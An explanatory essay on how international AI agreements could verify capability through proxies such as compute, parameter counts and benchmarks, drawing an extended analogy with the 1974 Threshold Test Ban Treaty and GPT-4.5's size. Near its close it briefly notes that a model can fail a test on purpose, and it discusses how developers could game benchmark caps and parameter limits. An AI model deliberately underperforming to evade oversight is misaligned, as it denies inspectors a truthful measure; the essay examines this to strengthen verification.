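# Can AI capability be verified through compute, model size and other proxies?

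## Why capability has no unit, and what inspectors need instead

Each party to an international agreement to limit or slow the development of artificial intelligence would need a way to check that the others were complying. Arms control has had such methods for decades. A treaty can cap the number of missiles, and inspectors can count silos and launch tubes. With AI, governments worry about capability, meaning what a system can do when competent people try to get its best performance. Inspectors can't count capability, because it has no unit and nobody can observe it directly.

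Proposals for limiting AI therefore rely on proxies, which are observable quantities that stand in for ones that nobody can observe. Candidates include a model's size, the computation used to train it, its test scores and the number of chips in a country's data centres. A verification regime is the set of declarations, measurements and inspections used to check a proxy, and a threshold is the value above which a duty or prohibition applies. A government that sets a threshold is limiting the proxy in the hope of also limiting capability.

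### Where the numbers come from

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model's size is the number of parameters it has. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from text and other data, and the model predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Engineers track the average error, called the pretraining loss, as it falls during the run. They also know how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run uses. Training compute is that number plus the operations used in any later training.

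A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not very good at doing a job. The developer therefore trains it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The developer sets tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug in a program, lets the model attempt each one many times, and adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. RL can make a model much more skilled without changing its recorded pretraining loss, because that loss was measured on an earlier version of the model.

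Running a trained model also takes computation, called inference compute. This includes the computation for any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. ARC-AGI-3, one of a series of puzzle benchmarks run by the ARC Prize foundation, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at its medium setting for reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, with identical parameters. The cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 at the maximum setting, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. An inspector who had recorded everything about the model's training would still not know which score to expect.

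These numbers also become available at different times. A developer can state the model's size and planned training compute before training begins. The loss can be measured during pretraining. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and that model may already break the agreement.

### Why progress is hard to put on a scale

AI capability has no unit that can be added up across sites, as kilograms of plutonium can. Nobody knows how to add a proof of a theorem to a working piece of software, or how many translated novels equal either. Researchers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score, but these measure capability poorly.

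The journalist Timothy B. Lee traces scores on one of them, a broad multiple-choice exam named MMLU, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 got 32.4%, GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4%. Later frontier models scored between 88% and 93%, and they could hardly go higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The models kept improving, but MMLU could no longer measure the improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder replacement, the best score in early 2025 was 13.4%. There is no way to convert scores on one exam into scores on the other.

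Errors in the questions are a bigger problem on some tests than on MMLU. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, cites a review of widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%. Lee also raises a deeper worry that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, while real work depends on other people, has goals that change halfway, and often produces results whose quality colleagues disagree about. To get around some of these problems, researchers have built indices that combine many benchmarks, as well as scales based on how long a task takes a person, but it is still unclear what either of these measures.

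There is no agreement on that question. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that is as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

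### Three definitions, and the inspection each would require

Definitions do exist, and Marcus had put his name to one a year earlier. The most ambitious is older. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of definitions from psychology and boiled them down to one line: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the line into a formula:

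Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with goals expressed as rewards that never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves that weight.

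Nobody can compute this number because K cannot be computed. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that works requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which will never stop. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that K can only be approximated.

An inspector could still use a sample of environments and an approximate weighting, but rival governments would have to agree on both. The weighting depends on K, which varies with the reference machine that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable machines to be small, yet a ten-bit shift in K changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold. The preference for simple environments is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, rejects the appeal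 to Occam's razor behind it.

Legg and Hutter show that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because Deep Blue is useless at everything except chess. That ranking is right for a theory of general intelligence, but an inspector worried about a system that is superb at breaking into computers and hopeless at everything else would want a different one.

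Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a complaint about tests of skill. If developers know the task in advance they can "buy" performance, either by building the answer in or by supplying unlimited practice data. So Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting, each task contributes the expected value of

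(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is high when the behaviour that works in the test differs a lot from the simplest behaviour that worked in training. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet also thinks Legg and Hutter were wrong to look for an absolute scale covering all possible minds, and argues that the human range of tasks is the only one we can sensibly use.

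The exact quantities again depend on shortest programs, so they can't be computed either. Even for a rough version, an inspector would have to ask for what goes into the denominator, the training data and the system's design, which are among the things developers guard most closely. The result might also mislead, because a model that learned to design pathogens from a huge amount of data would score poorly on efficiency but could still design them.

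The ARC-AGI benchmarks are Chollet's practical substitute. They are designed to limit the influence of priors and experience by using puzzles that need no learned knowledge and that the model has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency directly, but only in moves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the ratio of human moves to AI moves, squared, with the second-best of ten first-time players as the human standard. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 scores 1%. The score does not account for computation inside the model or for training data.

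The definition that Marcus signed is the easiest to apply. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls a system AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped most modern intelligence tests for people, and scores each of ten domains out of 10.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
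|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

An inspector could apply this framework by running the test batteries on the model and adding up the points, but two inspectors might get different totals. The framework is a list of task descriptions with examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people will produce different estimates. They also warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly criticizes averaging the scores, because strength in one domain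 can hide a complete lack of ability in another.

For a treaty, the ceiling on each domain's score seems a worse problem than the averaging. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is still worth 10 points on this scale. Under a cap of 80%, a developer could build a system that was superhuman at mathematics and programming, as long as it could not hear or form new memories. The scale measures the distance to a well-educated adult, and most of the dangers that would lead governments to negotiate lie beyond that level in at least one domain.

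### Uneven abilities, and the testers' share in a score

Testing an AI system on one ability gives only weak evidence about related abilities. People who are good at hard mathematics can generally also read a clock, but inferences of this kind often fail for AI systems. A Google model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that the best models did not reliably tell the time.

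Some of the unevenness, however, comes from the test. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics, and it was scoring 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled and went looking for the reason, which they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness, the software that connects the model to the game, was throwing away the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI kept the reasoning, had the model summarize old material when space ran short, and reported 38.3%. (The two percentages probably come from different sets of games, since OpenAI itself described the gain as a tripling.)

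Testers use prompts, tools and extra training to bring out a model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody found the way to elicit it, and inspectors can't tell which from the score alone. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test harness and 98.6% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a treaty had capped models at 80% on this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's legality would have depended on how the test harness was written.

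Testers can also overestimate capability. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness that engineers had built by hand for it, then 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the 97.1% came from the engineers' work. Chollet's rule, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, allows general-purpose settings that every customer can use and forbids anything made for the benchmark. That is reasonable for a competition, but a verification regime would have to write such a rule down and get adversaries to sign it. *A Definition of AGI* does not supply one, because it leaves open whether performance that depends on prompting is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

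### What the limit is for

How much all this matters depends on what a government wants from the number.

An inspector may only want to know which models deserve a closer look. The legal thresholds for training compute, at 10^25 and 10^26 operations, mostly serve this purpose. A crude proxy is good enough here if it rarely misses a dangerous model, because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and an evaluation that finds nothing.

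Or it may want a safeguard to take effect once a model can do a particular thing. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay if it doesn't. One of the suggested tripwires is the ability to advise a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The inspector needs a good test of that one ability, and the model's general intelligence hardly matters. Karnofsky proposes to anchor the test with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, but cheaper tests can stand in for them as long as a model that fails the cheaper test would almost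 certainly fail the hard one.

Capping or pacing development requires a much better measure. Two rivals that agree to stop at a certain level, or to advance no faster than a certain rate, need one scale that covers everything they care about, gives the same reading in both countries and still works several years later. Its error also has to be smaller than the lead a rival could gain by cheating. A score that varies by 36 points when the harness changes can still be used to select models for review, but it would be close to worthless as a ceiling on a rival's AI programme.

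Accurate measurement doesn't show that a rule is a good one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors could robustly confirm that a model used fewer than X operations, somebody would still have to show that staying under X addresses the danger.

### What a state declares, and what it leaves out

Suppose a state declares three data centres and lists what runs in each. An inspector has to find out whether the list is true and whether there is a fourth data centre. Nuclear inspectors call these the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors were checking the nuclear material that Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme elsewhere.

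Baker and colleagues apply the distinction to AI and divide each half in two. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared computing, they have to account for all use of the data centres they know about, since undeclared work can go on inside a declared building. They also have to satisfy themselves that there is no hidden data centre or large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work.

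Benchmarks and loss figures are proxies that help only with correctness, because inspectors can't test a model they have never been shown. To check completeness, inspectors have more reason to look for things that take up space, draw electricity or employ people who might talk.

### Five tests for a proxy

Any candidate can be put to the same questions.

1. Does it track capability? A higher number should mean a model that can do more, and the relation has to hold among the newest models, where there are few examples to learn from.
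2. Does the number exist early enough? A score that arrives after training can hold up a release. It can't prevent the model from existing, or from being stolen.
3. Can outsiders check it? If the only record is a developer's own log, inspectors need access to the log and some reason to believe it, and the developer needs some assurance that its secrets will not leave with them.
4. Does it resist gaming? Developers will learn exactly how the number arises and will have strong reasons to change it cheaply.
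5. Does it keep its meaning over time? Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same capability from less compute, wears away any limit on compute. Tests wear out as well. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.37%. By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a harness that preserved its reasoning, and ARC Prize was planning a successor for early 2027.

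The problem of gaming is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The law is usually stated more bluntly, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. England's window tax of 1696 is an early example. Windows were a sensible proxy for wealth, and an assessor could count them from the street. Owners then bricked up their windows, which lowered the count without making them any less wealthy.

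Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its improvement over the preceding Opus model was far smaller on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and that it did worse than that older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though the private test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

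In that case the developer wanted a high score. Under a cap it would want a low one, which is much easier to get. It could run the plain harness at the medium setting and skip spending a week on the prompts.

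## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a limit on bomb yields that had to be inferred

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the explosive energy a bomb releases, and a kiloton is 10^12 calories, about the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. Neither government could measure yields in the other's country, so each intended to infer them from tremors recorded thousands of kilometres away.

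Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the two delegations drafted the treaty with the threshold left blank for their leaders to fill in at the Moscow summit. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because the Secretary of Defense had insisted overnight on at least that much. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, and van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

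The treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, because designers can't predict the yield of a new device exactly. A companion treaty in 1976 put the same limit on single explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation, so that neither country could evade the limit by calling a weapons test industrial. The Senate ratified neither treaty for years, but both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

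### From a tremor to a yield

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how seismologists calculate an explosion's magnitude. The explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and reach a seismic station first. A seismologist measures the largest swing in the first few seconds (A, in nanometres) and the duration of one cycle (T, in seconds). The magnitude is log(A/T) plus a correction for the distance to the explosion. Readings differ considerably between stations, so seismologists correct for the local ground and average the results from many stations.

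The second step turns magnitude into yield:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. Since b is about 0.75, doubling the yield adds only 0.23 to the magnitude, so a small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield.

American seismologists got their constants from explosions whose yields they knew, mostly American tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. They had almost no announced yields for Soviet tests. This mattered because the rock differs between test sites. The mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude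 in Kazakhstan, so the formula for that site needs a larger value of *a*.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give constants for both sites that came out of years of work on the problem. For Semipalatinsk a is 4.45 and b is 0.75. For Nevada they are 3.92 and 0.81. Suppose that stations around the world record an explosion of magnitude 6.08:

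- With the Semipalatinsk constants, log(yield) = (6.08 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.17, which is about 150 kilotons.
- With the Nevada constants, log(yield) = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, which is about 465 kilotons.

A test right at the limit looks like one at three times the limit. The exact figures depend on the constants used. The constants in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) would give about 130 and 370 kilotons, a ratio of nearly three, though its Nevada line describes explosions below 150 kilotons and must be extrapolated to reach the second figure.

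The United States had seen this error in one of its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion, named LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island where the underlying rock is colder than Nevada's. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### How the wrong constant became an accusation

Anyone could therefore have known by the late 1960s that Soviet tests needed a correction, but its size was disputed. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, write that the US government rejected the evidence for any correction until 1977 and then subtracted 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes, although studies already pointed to a correction of at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

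Even a small correction to the magnitude changes the yield estimate substantially. After 1976 the largest Soviet tests rose from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2, and the Nevada formula that Evernden and Marsh use converts 6.2 to about 630 kilotons. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude first lowers the estimate to 355 kilotons, still a flagrant violation. Subtracting 0.45, their preferred value for Semipalatinsk, lowers it to about 175, and subtracting 0.5 would lower it to the treaty's limit of 150.

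The evidence for a large correction was good, because some of it did not involve P waves. An explosion also produces Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely miss the hot rock beneath Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests. With the Nevada constants, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.35 made the two estimates agree for the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 did so for Semipalatinsk. P-wave travel times, which also depend on rock temperature, separately indicated a correction of 0.45 at Semipalatinsk.

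The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* calls any such correction an educated guess at best, and portrays the Carter administration's decision to adopt one in 1977 as a way to avoid challenging the Soviet Union. Its better argument is that tests in the same area share the same error, so one can compare their yields very accurately. The largest tests in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the signing, so if the Soviets had been testing up to the limit before then, they must have exceeded it afterwards.

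But that whole argument depends on the "if". Comparing Soviet tests with each other shows which were bigger, but not where 150 kilotons lies on the scale. The Office of Technology Assessment reports two innocent explanations for the growth: the same pattern had appeared at the site in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets may have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

The office also looked at the tests as a group. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. This is expected when countries test up to a limit, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will be estimated slightly high. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded from statistical studies that the Soviets were observing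 a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh were a little less sure about the five largest tests, which averaged about 175 kilotons even with the 0.45 correction. They thought that these tests might have somewhat exceeded the limit, or that the rock or a slight error in the curve might explain the excess.

### Which errors a cheat can use

Officials commonly described the seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that a country still couldn't safely test at 300 kilotons, because much of the error is random and the country can't know in advance which way it will go. A 300-kiloton test would have about one chance in 40 of being estimated below 150, and a second test would face the same odds.

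Systematic error, which pushes every estimate the same way, is more dangerous. A country that knows the other side's constant is too high can test above the limit every time and appear to comply. Here the constant was too low, so a compliant country appeared to violate the limit. More stations would not have helped, because averaging removes only random error. The remedy was to calibrate the estimates using explosions at the Soviet site whose yields were known by other means.

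The treaty's original protocol provided for this by requiring each side to hand over yields and other data for two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, but only once the treaty was ratified. Senators held up ratification partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, which in turn delayed the data that would have improved the measurements. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the protocol also gave no independent way to check the yields a country handed over. A government that understated the yields of its calibration shots would have made all its later tests look smaller too.

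Van der Vink and Paine think the technical dispute was mostly a pretext. In their account, the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed any further limits on testing and exaggerated the uncertainty to put off discussing them. Their paper favours a complete ban, so they were not neutral. Still, it is hard to see why a government worried mainly about uncertainty would have waited until the late 1980s to obtain the calibration data.

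### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats break a deadlock. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* recounts that they agreed on an experiment in which both sides would measure the yields of two nuclear explosions on site, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. The Nevada test took place in August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test on September 14.

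The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave spreads through the rock, crushing the cable and shorting it out from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable gets shorter, which gives the speed of the shock wave. A larger explosion drives a faster wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock, and the hot mantle far below doesn't affect the result.

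An explosion measured this way also gives the seismic constant. If the cable indicated 120 kilotons, for example, and distant stations averaged a magnitude of 6.01, then with b at 0.75 the constant would be 6.01 − 0.75 × log(120), or 4.45. Seismologists could also apply the new constant to old recordings, so the Soviet Union was letting the Americans recheck its whole testing record. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions the argument that a government with violations to hide would never have offered this. One explosion is not enough for a reliable calibration, because every reading has some scatter and a calibration holds only where the geology is similar.

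The office estimated that calibration would reduce the uncertainty of seismic estimates at the Soviet site to a factor of 1.3, the same as the administration claimed for CORRTEX. It thought inspectors could leave once they had calibrated the site, but the administration wanted CORRTEX used at every test above 50 kilotons. In a statement on the day of the second explosion (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan called the method effective and nonintrusive and urged the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

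In June 1990, negotiators finished new protocols that provide for hydrodynamic measurement (the family of methods that includes CORRTEX), seismic monitoring and on-site inspection, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate consented unanimously on September 25, and the treaty entered into force on December 11, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

The limit had also lost much of its military importance by then. It did not take effect until 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the threshold and assumed that the Soviets were doing the same. Later, designers became better at predicting the yield of a large weapon from a smaller test, and more accurate missiles reduced the need for large weapons. Both countries could keep improving their arsenals without testing above 150 kilotons.

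The earlier SALT I agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, had the same problem. It froze the number of missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could count them, but satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried. Between 1970 and 1975, the United States fitted 550 of its silos with three-warhead Minuteman III missiles, which raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union soon deployed multiple warheads of its own. A count of AI chips has the same weakness, because algorithmic progress lets developers train more capable models on the same number of chips.

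### What carries over to AI

Governments that limit AI through training compute would also rely on a formula, in this case relating compute to capability, and they would have to fit it to models they know well. A formula fitted to American models would give wrong estimates for a Chinese developer who got more or less capability out of each operation. Somebody would have to choose a correction while experts disagreed about its size and politicians cared about the result.

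The 36-point gap between harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 is a systematic error rather than a random one, and the developer can choose its direction. A model can also fail a test on purpose. Disguising a nuclear test was much harder. A country could muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity, but virtually all the experts whom the Office of Technology Assessment consulted agreed that this would not defeat monitoring of tests above 10 kilotons.

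Seismologists had further advantages that AI inspectors lack. Stations around the world detect any explosion of 150 kilotons, so a secret test near the limit was nearly impossible. A training run emits no such signal, which is partly why there are proposals to verify how chips are used. Analysts could also study more than 200 Soviet tests as a group, whereas a country trains only a few frontier models a year.

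The comparison with AI fails most seriously on calibration. Yield has a unit, although the two countries may have differed slightly over which part of the energy to count. It also has a physical connection to the shock wave, so measurements from a cable in the ground could be used to check the seismic formula. Capability has no unit and no such physical connection. Two governments could run a joint experiment on the same AI model, but they would be comparing one set of tests with another, without an equivalent of the cable to establish which was correct. The rock under Semipalatinsk also did not change, so a constant measured in 1988 still applied to a test in 1989, whereas algorithmic progress would keep changing the constant for AI.

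## GPT-4.5 and the failure of model size as a measure

The number of parameters is the simplest proxy for capability, and for years it worked fairly well. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was much better at nearly everything. On February 27, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Less than seven weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer API, because a far cheaper model performed as well or better on much of the same work.

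### A very large model of unknown size

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes the model as "very large and compute-intensive" without giving a parameter count, and Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reports that the company declined to provide one. Every figure for its size is therefore an outsider's estimate. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, the researcher Nathan Lambert based his on the common belief that GPT-4 had over a trillion parameters and on estimates that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much training compute. He calculated that if OpenAI had used five times the parameters and twice the data, GPT-4.5 would have 5 to 7 trillion parameters. Lambert had no leaked information and warned that the estimate had big error bars.

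Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI, worked from the hardware instead. Using satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, it estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That gives a range of 86 million to 396 million chip-hours.

The price also suggested that GPT-4.5 was a large model. At launch, a million tokens of output cost $150, against $10 for OpenAI's standard model, GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "giant" and "expensive". According to Quartz, the company had too few chips to offer GPT-4.5 to all its paying customers at once.

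Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that people widely saw the result as disappointing. Lambert could find no clear jump in the abilities that benchmarks measure. When OpenAI brought out its cheaper replacement in April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* put the scores side by side (in percent):

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
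| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7 | 48.1 | 87.3 |
| General exam (MMLU) | 90.8 | 90.2 | 86.9 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0 | 54.6 | 49.3 |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 37.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 |

GPT-4.1's size is also secret, but its output cost $8 per million tokens, about a nineteenth of GPT-4.5's price. The other model, o3-mini, was an early reasoning model, which OpenAI trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its reasoning models of the time on GPT-4o and an even smaller version of it. GPT-4.5's clearest lead was in factual recall. It scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini.

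The extra size did improve GPT-4.5, possibly by about as much as anyone should have expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow looked at eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and presumably similar methods. The relation between their pretraining compute and their scores predicts how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be, and GPT-4.5 was at least that much better. Among models built the same way, the bigger one is usually better, but developers had found another way to build them, which made size less useful to inspectors.

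OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably took less training compute, whereas every earlier numbered GPT model had taken more than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods of reasoning training, which takes place after pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. With the new methods, tripling the compute for later training improved performance at least as much as tripling it for pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on later training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited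 data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than the company had while Anthropic was beating it at coding. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its whole development, including experiments, probably used more computation.

### Why the parameter count misleads

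Model size was already an unreliable measure of capability before reasoning models. In 2021 the AI company DeepMind built Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. A year later it used roughly the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer that cuts the parameters to a quarter can train on about four times as much text with the same compute.

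DeepMind had worked out the better balance by training more than 400 smaller models, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts, and fitting a formula to their pretraining loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because text is never fully predictable. With DeepMind's fitted values for A, B, α and β, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds about 0.25, so its main shortage was text. For Chinchilla the figures are about 0.08 and 0.16.

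Chinchilla uses every parameter to process every token. Most of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, in which many layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, also have shared experts that process every token. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed in October 2026, has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The number of parameters used per token largely determines how much arithmetic the model needs, and the total number largely determines how much memory it needs.

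A treaty would have to state which parameter count it meant, and two counts may not be enough. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables for short sequences of words. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. DeepSeek could truthfully declare 8, 16, 552 or 748 billion. According to the report, the model has a third as many parameters as the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, but the share is nearly half if the tables are counted.

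Developers could evade a limit based on any of these definitions. If the limit applied to active parameters, they could add more experts. If it applied to total parameters, they might split one model into several, each under the limit, and write an ordinary program that sends each request to the right one.

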